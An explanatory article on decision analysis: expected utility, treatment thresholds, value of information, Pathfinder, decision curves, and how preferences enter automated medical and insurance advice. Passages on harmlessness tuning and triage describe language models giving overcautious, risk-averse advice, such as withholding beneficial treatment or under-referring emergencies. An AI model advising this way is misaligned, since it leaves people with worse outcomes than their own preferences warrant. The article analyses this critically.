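# Decision Analysis and the Alignment of Automated Advice with Human Objectives

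## What decision analysis is and how it defines aligned advice

Decision analysis is an applied discipline for choosing under uncertainty. A decision analyst works with the person or body who has to choose, the decision maker, to identify the options, how likely each option's possible results are, and how much each result would matter to the decision maker. A calculation then combines the likelihoods and values to rank the options. Keeney, in *Decision Analysis*, an overview for outsiders, calls the discipline "a formalization of common sense" for problems too complex to settle by common sense alone. Businesses, doctors and governments have used it since the 1960s. It also gives an exact meaning to the question, now asked about artificial intelligence, of whether a system's recommendation serves what the person wants.

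### Origins

The theory behind decision analysis came before the practice. In the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences obey a few rules of consistency chooses as if maximising the average of some numerical scale, called utility. They assumed the probabilities were known, as they are for dice. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage removed that assumption by deriving probability and utility together from a person's preferences. A probability could then express one person's degree of belief in an event that will happen only once.

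Many statisticians disliked the use of judgmental probabilities. In *Decision Analysis*, a memoir of the field's beginnings, Howard Raiffa (2002) recalls that his colleagues at Columbia opposed them so violently that he became a "closet subjectivist". At Harvard Business School, he and Robert Schlaifer met problems that sampling could not settle, where the only evidence was the judgment of a production manager or a marketing specialist. They collected such judgments, many from engineers and marketing people at DuPont and Ford. To the complaint that one should not build a logical edifice on such poor inputs, Savage replied, "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void."

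Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, coined the name "decision analysis" for the application of theory to large practical problems. *Engineering Good Decisions* (Matheson and three co-authors, 2026) recounts that a participant in a seminar at General Electric had asked him whether his teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard said "Of course", and spent the night wondering how. He later used the name in a 1966 paper, and Raiffa settled on it independently. The discipline's interest in machine advice began well before language models. In the 1980s several of Howard's students, including Eric Horvitz and David Heckerman, brought probability and utility into artificial intelligence, when most of the field worked with logical rules. In *Decision Analysis: Practice and Promise*, Howard hoped that "intelligent decision systems" running on computers would spread the benefits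 of the method more widely than human analysts could.

### What a decision rests on

In decision analysis, every decision rests on alternatives, information and preferences. The alternatives are the things the decision maker could do. Raiffa later wrote that his 1968 textbook paid too little attention to finding the problem, stating the objectives and generating the alternatives. This omission matters because a calculation can only compare alternatives that someone has already listed.

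Information is what the decision maker knows or believes about what will happen, expressed as probabilities. Preferences are how much the decision maker values each possible outcome. Analysts take care to keep the two separate. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, argues that an estimate of risk should rest on facts and not on the wishes of the person who will use it, which should matter only when that person chooses. An engineer who inflates the probability of a failure because it would be terrible counts its severity twice, once in the probability and again in the value of the outcome.

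Expected utility puts the two back together. Write p(s) for the probability of a state of the world s, and u(a, s) for the utility to the decision maker of having taken option a when s turns out to be the case. The expected utility of the option is then

EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a, s),

the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. The decision maker should take the option for which this number is highest.

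The case for using the average rather than, say, the worst case rests on axioms about preferences, usually stated today as four. First, the decision maker can compare any two options, even if only to judge them equally good (completeness). Second, preferences do not run in a circle, so someone who prefers surgery to drugs and drugs to waiting also prefers surgery to waiting (transitivity). Third, if one result is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one (continuity). Fourth, someone who prefers one option to another still prefers it when both are mixed into lotteries with the same chance of the same third result (independence). Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks options by expected utility, for some utility function u.

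Transitivity is the easiest of these to defend. A patient with circular preferences would pay a little to exchange waiting for drugs, a little more to exchange drugs for surgery, and more again to return to waiting. Independence is harder to defend, because some people value certainty for its own sake and would give up a lot to eliminate a small risk. Continuity gives the analyst a way to measure utility. The analyst sets full health at 1 and death at 0, then asks a patient what risk of death would make an otherwise curative operation exactly as good as living with the condition. If the answer is 5%, the condition has a utility of 0.95.

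The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so an analyst can multiply every utility by five or add a hundred to each without changing the ranking of the options. The axioms rule out combinations of preferences that conflict with one another, but they don't determine what anyone should want, so a patient may dread surgery more than the disease.

### Prescribing and describing

Decision analysis prescribes how a person with given beliefs and preferences should choose. Raiffa traces his "advice-giving orientation" to his first job in military operations research. When his student Jack Grayson set out to describe how oil prospectors made drilling decisions, Raiffa steered him toward advising them instead.

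Accounts of how people actually choose are quite different. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Most chose the safe programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but most chose the gamble when the same outcomes were described as deaths. No single utility function over the numbers of people who live and die fits both choices. In *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, Phillips asks what purpose decision analysis serves if real decision makers are not rational. After more than fifty years of practice, he answers that the analyst builds a model good enough for the client to try out possible futures, with "no optimizing" and no instructions about what to do.

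In one of Phillips's cases, the board of a British manufacturer had refused for 11 months to redesign a best-selling product that had nearly killed a user. Phillips and the managing director drew up a decision tree, a diagram of the options and their possible consequences, and the new design came out ahead. Board members disputed several of the probabilities and financial values, so the analysts changed them one after another and recalculated. The old product came out ahead only when they made three of the changes together, and no member believed all three. The board approved the redesign at that meeting. Advice can evidently be sound even when people dispute its inputs, provided that somebody checks which changes to the inputs would reverse it.

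Phillips finds that a client's preferences are often "ill formed or absent" at the start and take shape during the analysis, whereas the textbook view assumes that the client already has preferences and the analyst just identifies them. If Phillips is right, an automated adviser that asks no questions will sometimes have no definite preferences to match.

### A patient who may be ill

In a simple medical decision, a patient may have a disease, and the choice is whether to treat now or hold off. Compared with the right decision for that patient, treating someone who turns out to be healthy reduces utility by 1, because of the side effects and the trouble, and leaving a sick patient untreated reduces it by 10.

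| | Patient has the disease | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0 | 1 |
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |

Call the cost of the needless treatment c_FP, for false positive, and the cost of the missed disease c_FN, for false negative. If the probability of disease is p, treating has an expected cost of (1 − p) · c_FP, because it goes wrong only when the patient is healthy. Holding back has an expected cost of p · c_FN. Treatment is the better choice when

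(1 − p) · c_FP < p · c_FN,

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, which here is 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 0.091. The patient's probability of disease is 0.2, well above the threshold. Treating therefore has a lower expected loss (0.8 × 1 = 0.8) than not treating (0.2 × 10 = 2).

The two zeros in the table are there for simplicity. *The threshold model revisited* gives the general form, which goes back to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer and has a separate utility for each of the four combinations of treatment and disease. Only two differences between those utilities affect the choice: how much a sick patient gains from treatment and how much a healthy one loses by it. For a treatment that often fails sick patients, the 10 in the table would be a smaller number.

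The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer a preference from a cut-off. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* calculates that someone who treats whenever the probability of disease is above 5%, and never when it is below, is acting as if a missed disease were 19 times as bad as a needless treatment. A cut-off that looks like a technical setting therefore implies a preference, even if nobody chose it to express one.

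At a probability of 0.2, four out of five patients who take the treatment do not need it. Each of them made a good decision and got a result they would rather have avoided. Decision analysts call a decision good if it follows from the alternatives, information and preferences that the decision maker had at the time, and an outcome good if the decision maker likes it. Good decisions should bring better outcomes on average, but a single outcome is weak evidence about the decision behind it. Even specialists can confuse the two. Paté-Cornell describes a patient who declined a surgical test that an AI system had recommended, and says that after 25 years free of cancer "her decision turned out to be the right one". By the discipline's own standard, the decision was already right or wrong when she made it, and the healthy years since are only weak evidence of which it was.

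### What a test is worth

The doctor in the example could also find out more before choosing. The value of information is the gain in expected utility from learning something before making the choice. In an early paper on the method, Ronald Howard singled out the ability to put an economic value on removing some or all uncertainty as particularly important.

If a perfect test were free and carried no risk, the doctor could treat everyone who is sick and no one else, and the expected loss would fall to 0. Without the test, the best choice is to treat, which has an expected loss of 0.8. The test is therefore worth 0.8. If it did involve pain and danger, a patient should refuse it when they add up to more than that.

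Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test detects 90% of the sick and clears 90% of the healthy. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.2 to about 0.69, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.03, so the doctor treats only after a positive result. The remaining errors have an expected loss of 0.28, with 0.08 from healthy patients who test positive and 0.2 from sick patients who test negative. This test is worth 0.52. Now suppose a test is right only 60% of the time for both sick and healthy patients. A negative result lowers the probability to 0.14, which is still above the treatment threshold of 0.091. The doctor therefore treats whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing even though it carries information about the disease.

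*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) turned this into a rule with two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the first, the doctor withholds treatment without testing. Above the second, the doctor treats without testing. Between them, the doctor tests and acts on the result. For the 90% test in the example, the thresholds are about 1% and 47% if the test carries no risk. Any risk from the test brings them closer together.

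### Advice that fits the decision maker

Paté-Cornell applied this framework to AI in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples* (2025). She treats alignment as the question of how to design and use AI in decisions under uncertainty so that "the system's recommendations fit the preferences of the decision-maker". Much of her argument concerns attitudes to risk, but the idea applies to preferences in general. Advice is aligned when it recommends what the decision maker's own preferences would favour, given sound information. In the formula, this is the option with the highest expected utility when p comes from the best available evidence and u is the decision maker's utility rather than that of the software company, the hospital or the average patient.

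The same recommendation can therefore be aligned for one patient and misaligned for the next. Suppose a second patient also has a probability of 0.2 but finds the treatment much harder to bear, so she assigns a loss of 5 to a needless treatment and the same 10 to a missed disease. Her threshold is 5/15, or one third, and she should forgo treatment, because her expected loss is 2 without it and 4 with it. Although the two patients agree on every fact, the perfect test is worth 0.8 to the first and 2 to the second. Paté-Cornell writes that information should be neutral with respect to preferences. That is a fair demand on the content of a test result, but the value of obtaining the result depends on the patient's preferences.

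Accuracy is different from alignment. An adviser could correctly estimate the first patient's probability of disease as 0.2 and still advise against treatment, because its designers set the threshold at 0.5 to maximize the number of correct diagnoses. Following that advice would give the patient an expected loss of 2 instead of 0.8. Another adviser might use the right threshold, 0.091, but misread the scan, report a probability of 0.05, and also advise against treatment. The first adviser needs a different threshold and the second needs better evidence, but a patient who hears only the recommendation cannot tell which problem her adviser has.

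The risk threshold that misclassifies the fewest patients can be far from the one that best fits people's objectives. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It measures the harm of each outcome as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer found and treated, 5 for needless surgery and 0 for a healthy patient left alone. Treating a cancer therefore reduces harm by 80, and surgery minimises expected harm when the risk of malignancy is above 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. The threshold that misclassified the fewest patients in the data was 31%. The model detected 98% of cancers and correctly classified 61% of benign tumours at the 6% threshold, compared with 88% and 85% at 31%.

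Cancer was present in 41% of these patients. Combined with the published rates, this gives about 24 wrong classifications per hundred patients at the lower cut-off and 14 at the higher. It also means that about 8 patients per hundred die or become severely ill at the lower cut-off, and between 10 and 11 at the higher. The more accurate rule does more harm because it weighs missed cancers and needless operations equally. Wynants and colleagues warn that reliable estimates of how harmful each error is are rare and differ between health systems, so the 6% figure is an illustration, not a recommendation. Still, a rule that counts errors also relies on such an estimate, because it assumes that both errors are equally harmful, which hardly any patient would endorse.

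Something similar may hold for language models. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) tested models on emergency triage, where earlier work had found that they sent too few urgent cases to hospital. When the prompt stated how much worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary referral, the models' decisions shifted across most of the possible range, and at the upper end they caught nearly every emergency. The paper attributes much of the reported failure to an implicit preference against over-referral, and less to an inability to recognise urgent cases.

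Harmlessness, which AI developers commonly train for, also differs from alignment. A system that never recommends a treatment with side effects may look harmless, but its caution leaves the first patient with a loss of 2 instead of 0.8. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) found that tuning language models to be harmless, helpful and honest also made them more averse to risk. That change suits an investor or patient who is just as cautious, but it makes the advice fit a bolder one less well. Advice that fits a decision maker with cruel aims is aligned in Paté-Cornell's sense but harmful to everyone else, because her definition covers only whether advice matches a given set of preferences, not whether those preferences deserve to be served.

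An adviser who wants to meet the definition faces uncertainty about both what will happen and what the person wants. In the medical example, the first uncertainty is whether the patient has the disease and whether 0.2 is a sound estimate of the chance. Tests, records and the later course of the illness all provide evidence about this. But a system with only that probability cannot determine what to recommend, because treatment is right if a missed disease is more than four times as bad for the patient as a needless treatment, and wrong if it is less. Evidence for that ratio has to come from what she says or has chosen before, not from a scan, and she may not have made up her mind.

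## Where preferences enter an automated recommendation

A prediction can be neutral between people who want different things, but a recommendation cannot. The argument for this claim has three premises:

1. A probability describes how likely an event is. Anyone can check a set of probabilities against what later happens without knowing what the patients want.
2. A recommendation picks one option. If each option would be a mistake in some circumstances, the right pick depends on how bad the mistakes are as well as on how likely they are.
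3. People differ in how bad they find those mistakes, and the facts about the disease do not settle who is right.

It follows that any rule for turning probabilities into recommendations assumes some ratio between the costs of the mistakes.

Two patients with the same probability of disease can need opposite advice if their preferences differ. Suppose an accurate model gives both a probability of 0.2. The first is the patient from the earlier example, who should take the treatment because her threshold is 0.091. The second also assigns a loss of 1 to a needless treatment but only 2, not 10, to a missed disease, perhaps because he is old and the disease is slow. His threshold is 1/3, so he should hold off. His expected loss is 0.4 if he waits and 0.8 if he takes the treatment.

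The two patients need different advice only when the probability of disease is between 0.091 and 0.333. Below that range both should wait, and above it both should take the treatment. A model that separates the sick from the healthy more sharply puts fewer people in the range, so preferences affect the advice less often, but they still matter unless the model removes nearly all the uncertainty.

Two people who both fully understand the disease may still fear it to different degrees. A doctor might think the second patient doesn't understand how unpleasant the disease is. If so, the patient has a fact wrong, and information can correct it.

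In Paté-Cornell's medical case, a patient had two reasons for declining a surgical test that an AI system had recommended. The system used her scan, her age and the risk to the general population, but she also knew her own and her family's medical history. She was also less risk averse than the system. If it had given her a probability and not just a recommendation, she could have adjusted the probability for her family history and then applied her own preferences. Paté-Cornell suspects that many patients adopt such advice because the system generally has more knowledge than they do, without considering that the advice may not reflect their attitude to risk.

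### How preferences get into a learned system

The preference in an alarm threshold is the easiest to find, because anyone who knows the threshold can calculate the relative weight it gives to missed cases and false alarms. A hospital's staff may set the threshold at a probability of 0.5 only to keep the number of alerts manageable, but patients still get advice that treats the two errors as equally bad.

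Preferences can also enter during training, through the loss function, which is the penalty that the training process tries to make as small as possible. Suppose a model reports a number q for patients whose true probability of disease is 0.2. If the penalty is the squared error, its average is

0.2 · (1 − q)² + 0.8 · q²,

which is smallest at q = 0.2, so training pushes the model toward the true probability. If the penalty is the absolute error, the average is 0.2 · (1 − q) + 0.8 · q. This is smallest at q = 0, so the model reports that these patients are healthy, as if someone had set a threshold of 0.5.

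Developers who worry about missed disease can count every sick patient ten times in the squared error. The value of q that minimizes this error is then 2/(2 + 0.8), or about 0.71. This number combines the evidence with a ten-to-one preference, although it looks like a probability. The second patient would compare it with his threshold of 0.333 and accept a treatment he should decline.

Preferences also enter through the choice of what to predict. A model trained on medical records to predict whether doctors treated a patient learns the doctors' thresholds for treatment along with their knowledge. Paté-Cornell mentions that advice can be misaligned when it reflects the past decisions of a crowd in a different environment.

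Online shops use the choices and satisfaction of similar customers to predict what a new one will like. Bundorf and Polyakova (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Healthcare*, doubt that this "consumers-like-you" approach suits medicine, because it assumes that the earlier consumers chose well. The economists point out that earlier consumers who chose well would not have needed advice. Building in an expert's judgement instead applies the expert's preferences to every patient.

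Developers of language models also train them on people's ratings of answers. A rater who marks an answer down because it sounds reckless is expressing a preference about risk, and training carries that preference into advice for people the rater has never met. This may partly explain the increase in risk aversion that Ouyang and colleagues measured after tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. Nobody wrote down an error ratio, so researchers can recover it only by testing how the finished model behaves.

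### Pathfinder

Some older systems kept their preferences in a table that anyone could read. In 1983, researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began work on Pathfinder, which helps pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases from tissue under a microscope. General pathologists find this hard, and in one study of almost 9,000 malignant lymphomas, specialists had to change the general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases in as many as 65% of cases. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) explains that most expert systems of the time imitated specialists' recommendations and so tended to copy their errors. Pathfinder uses probability and utility instead. It covers more than 60 diseases and 130 features, with more than 14,000 probabilities.

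Alongside the probabilities, Pathfinder has a utility for every pair of diseases. Write u(d_j, d_k) for the utility to a patient who has disease d_j and receives a diagnosis of d_k. The expected utility of diagnosing d_k is then

EU(d_k) = Σ p(d_j | observed features) · u(d_j, d_k),

where the sum runs over all the diseases d_j that the patient might have. This is the same calculation as for treating or holding back, with more than 60 possible states and as many possible diagnoses.

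It was difficult to put very different harms on one scale. A patient whose viral infection is mistaken for cat-scratch disease takes unnecessary antibiotics for several weeks, while a patient whose Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, is mistaken for mononucleosis, a benign infection, may die. For serious outcomes, the team asked Nathwani, the project's pathologist, to imagine himself as the patient and say what risk of death he would accept for a cure, as in the earlier example of the operation.

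For minor outcomes, he stated how much he would pay to avoid them, and the team converted those amounts into equivalent risks of death. His answers about small risks of death came to about $20 for each one-in-a-million chance. If he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, taking them was about as bad as a five-in-a-million chance of death, and so had a utility of 0.999995. The conversion works only for small risks. If it also held for large risks, someone who accepted $1,000 for a one-in-ten-thousand chance of death would have to accept certain death for $10 million.

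Heckerman and colleagues thought the utilities should be the patient's, since a pathologist only provides information. They describe a patient with a 0.9 probability of mononucleosis and a 0.1 probability of Hodgkin's disease. Waiting lowers the chance of surviving Hodgkin's disease, but treating it is highly invasive, and patients may differ greatly in how they weigh the two. Replacing one patient's utilities with another's could significantly change the diagnoses Pathfinder recommended. Questioning every patient would have taken too long and cost too much, so the team had the program display the probabilities and leave the decision to people, without recommending diagnoses. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* reports that the more complex version was at least as accurate as its own expert, so weak predictions were not the reason for withholding recommendations.

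The team let Pathfinder recommend which feature to examine next, using the value of information minus the cost of obtaining it. In an informal comparison, they substituted a crude set of utilities that gave the highest value to any diagnosis that correctly distinguished benign from malignant disease and the lowest to any other. The program's suggestions were often much the same, so the team considered it safe to base its suggestions on one person's utilities.

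This finding may not apply far beyond microscope examinations. Looking for another kind of cell on a slide adds almost no burden, so patients have little reason to disagree about whether to do it. A surgical test can cause pain and infection, and Paté-Cornell's patient had good reason to weigh those risks for herself.

An explicit table can still contain the wrong person's preferences, as Pathfinder's did when it used those of a pathologist. But a critic can see whose preferences they are, replace them and run the program again. A critic can't do this with a learned system, because it has no such table.

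### Decision curve analysis

Developers who leave the preferences to the users still have to decide whether a model is good enough to use, and the answer can differ from one user to the next. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a way to evaluate a model for many different preferences at once, using only the data on which researchers test it. The method starts from a threshold probability p_t and works out whom the model would treat at that threshold. Its net benefit is

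net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · p_t/(1 − p_t),

where TP is the number of sick patients treated (true positives), FP is the number of healthy patients treated (false positives) and n is the number of patients altogether.

The factor p_t/(1 − p_t) is the loss from a needless treatment divided by the loss from a missed disease, so it is 1/10 for the first patient and 1/2 for the second. A policy's net benefit is how much it reduces expected loss compared with treating nobody, measured in units of the loss from one missed disease. Treating nobody therefore always has a net benefit of 0.

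Suppose 20% of a group of patients have the disease. Two tests from the earlier example are right 90% and 60% of the time, for both sick and healthy patients. At the first patient's threshold, the better test has a net benefit of 0.18 − 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.172. The table gives the results for both patients and for someone whose threshold is 0.2.

| Threshold | Treat everyone | Follow the 90% test | Follow the 60% test | Treat no one |
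|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.091 (first patient) | 0.12 | 0.172 | 0.088 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.333 (second patient) | −0.2 | 0.14 | −0.04 | 0 |

Following the 90% test is the best policy in every row, and for any threshold between about 3% and 69%. A hospital can therefore adopt it for both patients without deciding whose preferences are right. Following the 60% test is worse for the first patient than treating everyone, and worse for the second than treating no one. If the 90% test is unavailable, following the 60% test is the best policy only for people with thresholds between about 14% and 27%.

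A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) suggest labelling the horizontal axis "preference", with people worried about disease at one end and people worried about the intervention at the other. In their hypothetical example, doctors use a model to decide which men need a biopsy for prostate cancer. The model is better than the alternatives at most thresholds, but below 2 or 3% it is better to biopsy every man.

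Net benefit also falls when a model's probabilities are misleading. Dividing them all by ten would still leave the men ranked in the right order, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and probably decline a biopsy he would have wanted.

The evaluation still depends partly on preferences, because someone has to choose the range of thresholds. People who can't agree on a single threshold may well agree on a range. Vickers and colleagues end their range at 20% because they think it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before accepting a prostate biopsy. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* uses thresholds from 5% to 20%, on the grounds that these are above the usual rate of bleeding but below the point at which doing nothing would be unreasonable.

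### Facts and rankings in an insurance experiment

Pathfinder's designers hoped that doctors and patients would learn to discuss decisions in terms of probabilities and utilities. People do not necessarily do much with better information, however, and an experiment on health insurance suggests that a ranking has more effect. Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, studied older Californians choosing a plan to cover their prescription drugs under Medicare, the American public insurance programme. They could choose from 22 plans for 2017. The researchers invited 29,451 patients of a medical group in Palo Alto, and assigned the 1,185 who enrolled at random to three groups:

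- The control group (384 people) received a reminder about enrolment and links to public sources of help.
- The information group (391 people) could use an online tool that estimated what each plan would cost them, given their own drugs, and displayed the government's quality rating in stars.
- The expert group (410 people) could use the same tool with a score out of 100 for each plan, and the words "recommended for you" beside the top three.

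The score combined only the estimated cost and the star rating, both of which the information group could also see. It added a judgement about the monetary value of quality, but no new facts about the plans.

In the control group, 28% of people switched plans. The rate was 1 percentage point higher in the information group, which could easily be chance, and 8 points higher in the expert group. The expert group's choices also reduced expected costs by $94 more than the control group's did. The information group's extra saving was about half as large and could also be chance. Even with the scores, people in the expert group were 8 points more likely than the control group to spend over an hour on the decision.

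Bundorf and colleagues distinguish learning, in which advice changes people's beliefs about a product's features, from interpretation, in which it changes how much they think those features matter. To separate the two, they fitted a statistical model of demand to people's choices. People in the information group chose as if an extra star were worth $740, and those in the expert group as if it were worth $257 less. The published version, *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?* (2024), reports a reduction of 37% in the value of an extra star and 14% in the value of the most popular brand. On this evidence, the ranking changed people's apparent preferences as well as informing them.

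Another possible explanation is that people followed the "recommended for you" label to save effort, without changing their minds about what a star is worth. The difference in switching between the information and expert groups was also significant only at the 10% level. Both groups saw the plans listed in order of the expert score, even though the score was hidden from the information group, so the experiment may understate the difference between supplying facts and supplying a ranking. The participants were also richer than most older Americans and, judging by the control group, nearly three times as likely to switch plans as people nationally.

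Whether the expert group benefited depends on what its members wanted. Someone who pays more for a familiar insurer may be making a mistake or may value good service, but the score did not account for brands. A system that gives only predictions avoids making that judgement for its users, but many of them may then stay with a plan that suits them badly.

### Whether information can be neutral

Philosophers have long disputed the idea that information is free of values. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*,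 describes an earlier hope that values might influence how scientists arrive at their ideas but not how they justify them. Rudner's argument is about justification. It also applies to software that reports "disease present", because someone had to decide how much evidence that report requires.

Rudner's argument applies even if the software only reports a probability and leaves the patient to decide what is strong enough. He argued that reporting a probability of 0.2 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.2, and that someone must still decide that the evidence for that number is sufficient.

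He is right, but much less depends on this decision. Suppose more evidence would have changed the estimate from 0.2 to 0.25. Neither patient should act differently, because both numbers lie between their thresholds. The error misleads only people whose thresholds fall between 0.2 and 0.25, and it does them little harm, because treating and waiting are almost equally good for someone that close to their threshold. A false report of "disease present" can badly mislead anyone who relies on it.

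Automated advice also has to express probabilities in a form people can use. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* concedes that critics found faults in Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion partly by considering the form in which scientists must communicate their results. The designers of a health app that describes risks as low, moderate or high face a similar problem. They have to decide which word fits a probability of 0.2, and if they choose "low", the first patient may feel reassured and decline a treatment she should take.

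Even an exact probability depends on earlier choices about what to measure. Paté-Cornell (2023), in *Two different aspects of biases in the use of AI*, accepts that AI-generated information is "not truly free of values", because it involves choosing data and a focus, but finds it more neutral about risk than automatic decisions. Later outcomes can show that an estimate of 0.2 should have been 0.3, but if nobody recorded pain, they cannot show that a model built to predict survival omits the months of pain that a particular patient most wants to avoid.

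## Objectives and trade-offs

The losses of 1 and 10 in the medical example are totals. A needless treatment may cost the patient money, cause her discomfort and keep her away from work for weeks, and a missed disease may shorten her life by years. Someone has to decide what goes into each total and how much each part counts. Decision analysts call the parts objectives, meaning things the decision maker wants more or less of. They use trade-off weights to state how much a change in one objective counts against a change in another.

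### What the decision is for

In value-focused thinking, a method Keeney set out in a 1992 book of that name, the analyst asks what the decision maker hopes to achieve before looking for options. People usually start with the options in front of them, such as two treatments a doctor has mentioned, but a clear objective can suggest options that nobody had considered. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, used the objectives of eleven stakeholders in a university campus to generate 691 alternatives for its energy supply.

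An analyst might draw out objectives by asking the decision maker for a wish list that describes an ideal option, then asking what the decision maker wants for each person affected. Keeney advises writing every answer with a verb, an object and a direction, as in "minimise recovery time". *VDDM*, a doctoral thesis on the method, finds that it falls short in practice in seven areas, including how to identify stakeholders and elicit their values.

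Some of the objectives a person lists will matter to them only because they lead to something else. Analysts call these means objectives, and call those that matter in themselves fundamental objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, give the example of learning. Knowledge is a means objective for someone who studies only to get a pay rise, but a fundamental one for someone who enjoys knowing the subject. An adviser therefore cannot tell which kind an objective is without asking the person why it matters.

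The distinction between means and fundamental objectives affects the result of an analysis. Suppose a patient wants less pain, and wants less inflammation only because inflammation causes pain. An analysis that scores treatments on both counts pain relief twice whenever it comes from reducing inflammation, and so favours anti-inflammatory drugs more than the patient's objectives justify. Means objectives are useful for thinking up treatments, but analysts should not use them to score treatments.

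Keeney lists nine properties of a good set of objectives. The set should be complete, covering everything that might reasonably affect the choice, and nonredundant, counting nothing twice. It should be decomposable, so that the analyst can assess performance on each objective separately and then combine the results. It should also be concise and contain only essential objectives. Each objective should be controllable (the choice can affect it), measurable (a clear scale exists for it), operational (the analyst can get the information to score it) and understandable to everyone involved.

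### The additive model and its weights

Once the decision maker has settled on a list, the usual way to combine the objectives is a weighted sum. Write x_i for an option's result on objective i, v_i for a scale that runs from 0 at the worst result under consideration to 1 at the best, and w_i for the objective's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The value of option a is then

V(a) = Σ w_i · v_i(x_i).

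Suppose the first patient turns out to have the disease and can choose between two treatments. Relief of her symptoms runs from none (0) to complete (1), and recovery time from 12 weeks (0) to 2 weeks (1). Treatment A removes 90% of the symptoms but takes 10 weeks to recover from, so it scores 0.9 and 0.2. Treatment B removes 60% and takes 3 weeks, so it scores 0.6 and 0.9. If relief has weight w and recovery has the rest,

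V(A) = 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w,

V(B) = 0.6w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.3w.

A is the better treatment only if w is above 0.7.

Analysts often obtain the weights by swing weighting. The patient imagines a treatment at the bottom of both scales, with no relief and a 12-week recovery. The analyst asks which of the two she would move to the top of its scale if she could move only one. She picks relief, and the analyst gives that move, or swing, 100 points. She then says how many points the other swing, from 12 weeks to 2, is worth. If she says 25, the weights are 100/125 = 0.8 for relief and 25/125 = 0.2 for recovery time, and A scores higher, 0.76 to 0.66.

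Asking her only how important recovery time is would not get a definite answer, because its importance depends on how much recovery time is at stake. Suppose every available treatment took between 2 and 3 weeks. An analyst who rescaled recovery to that range and kept its weight at 0.2 would count a difference of one week as heavily as a difference of ten weeks before. If every week matters equally, the shorter swing is worth 2.5 points instead of 25, and the weight should fall to about 0.02. A questionnaire that asks people to rate the importance of cost, quality and speed from one to five has the same problem, however carefully they answer, because it doesn't specify the ranges.

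The Analytic Hierarchy Process, another popular method, has people compare criteria in pairs. It runs the same risk unless the questions state the ranges. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) automates the method with language models and reports better agreement with expert judgement on a new benchmark of expert-annotated legal decisions.

### When adding up is legitimate

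The additive model requires that the value of improving one objective does not depend on how the option performs on the others. With three or more objectives, and some technical conditions, it is enough that the trade-off between any two does not depend on performance on the rest. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, mention a case from energy planning at the US Department of Defense, where both the likelihood and the impact of an attack matter. Cutting the likelihood from 20% to 10% reduces the expected loss by 10 if an attack would cost 100, but by only 1 if it would cost 10. No fixed weight on likelihood fits both situations, so the analysts merged the two objectives into one, vulnerability.

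A weighted sum of objectives requires a stronger condition when outcomes are uncertain. One treatment might give an even chance of complete relief with a slow recovery or no relief with a fast recovery. Another might give an even chance of complete relief with a fast recovery or no relief with a slow recovery. A weighted sum gives both treatments an expected value of 0.5, whatever the weights. A patient who especially wants to avoid the worst result on both objectives would prefer the first treatment, but an additive utility function cannot represent that preference.

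### Objectives that people leave out

Suppose the patient plays the violin, and Treatment A often leaves some numbness in the fingers. A scores 0.4 on preserving the feeling in her hands, and B scores 0.9. She gives the swing from worst to best on this scale 75 points, compared with 100 for relief and 25 for recovery.

| | Weight without the third objective | Weight with it | Treatment A | Treatment B |
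|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Recovery time | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Feeling in the hands | – | 0.375 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Value without the third objective | | | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Value with it | | | 0.625 | 0.75 |

B is now the better treatment, although the patient still values the relief swing four times as much as the recovery swing. The advice changes once the third objective's weight exceeds one sixth. Asking her more careful questions about relief and recovery would not have revealed the mistake.

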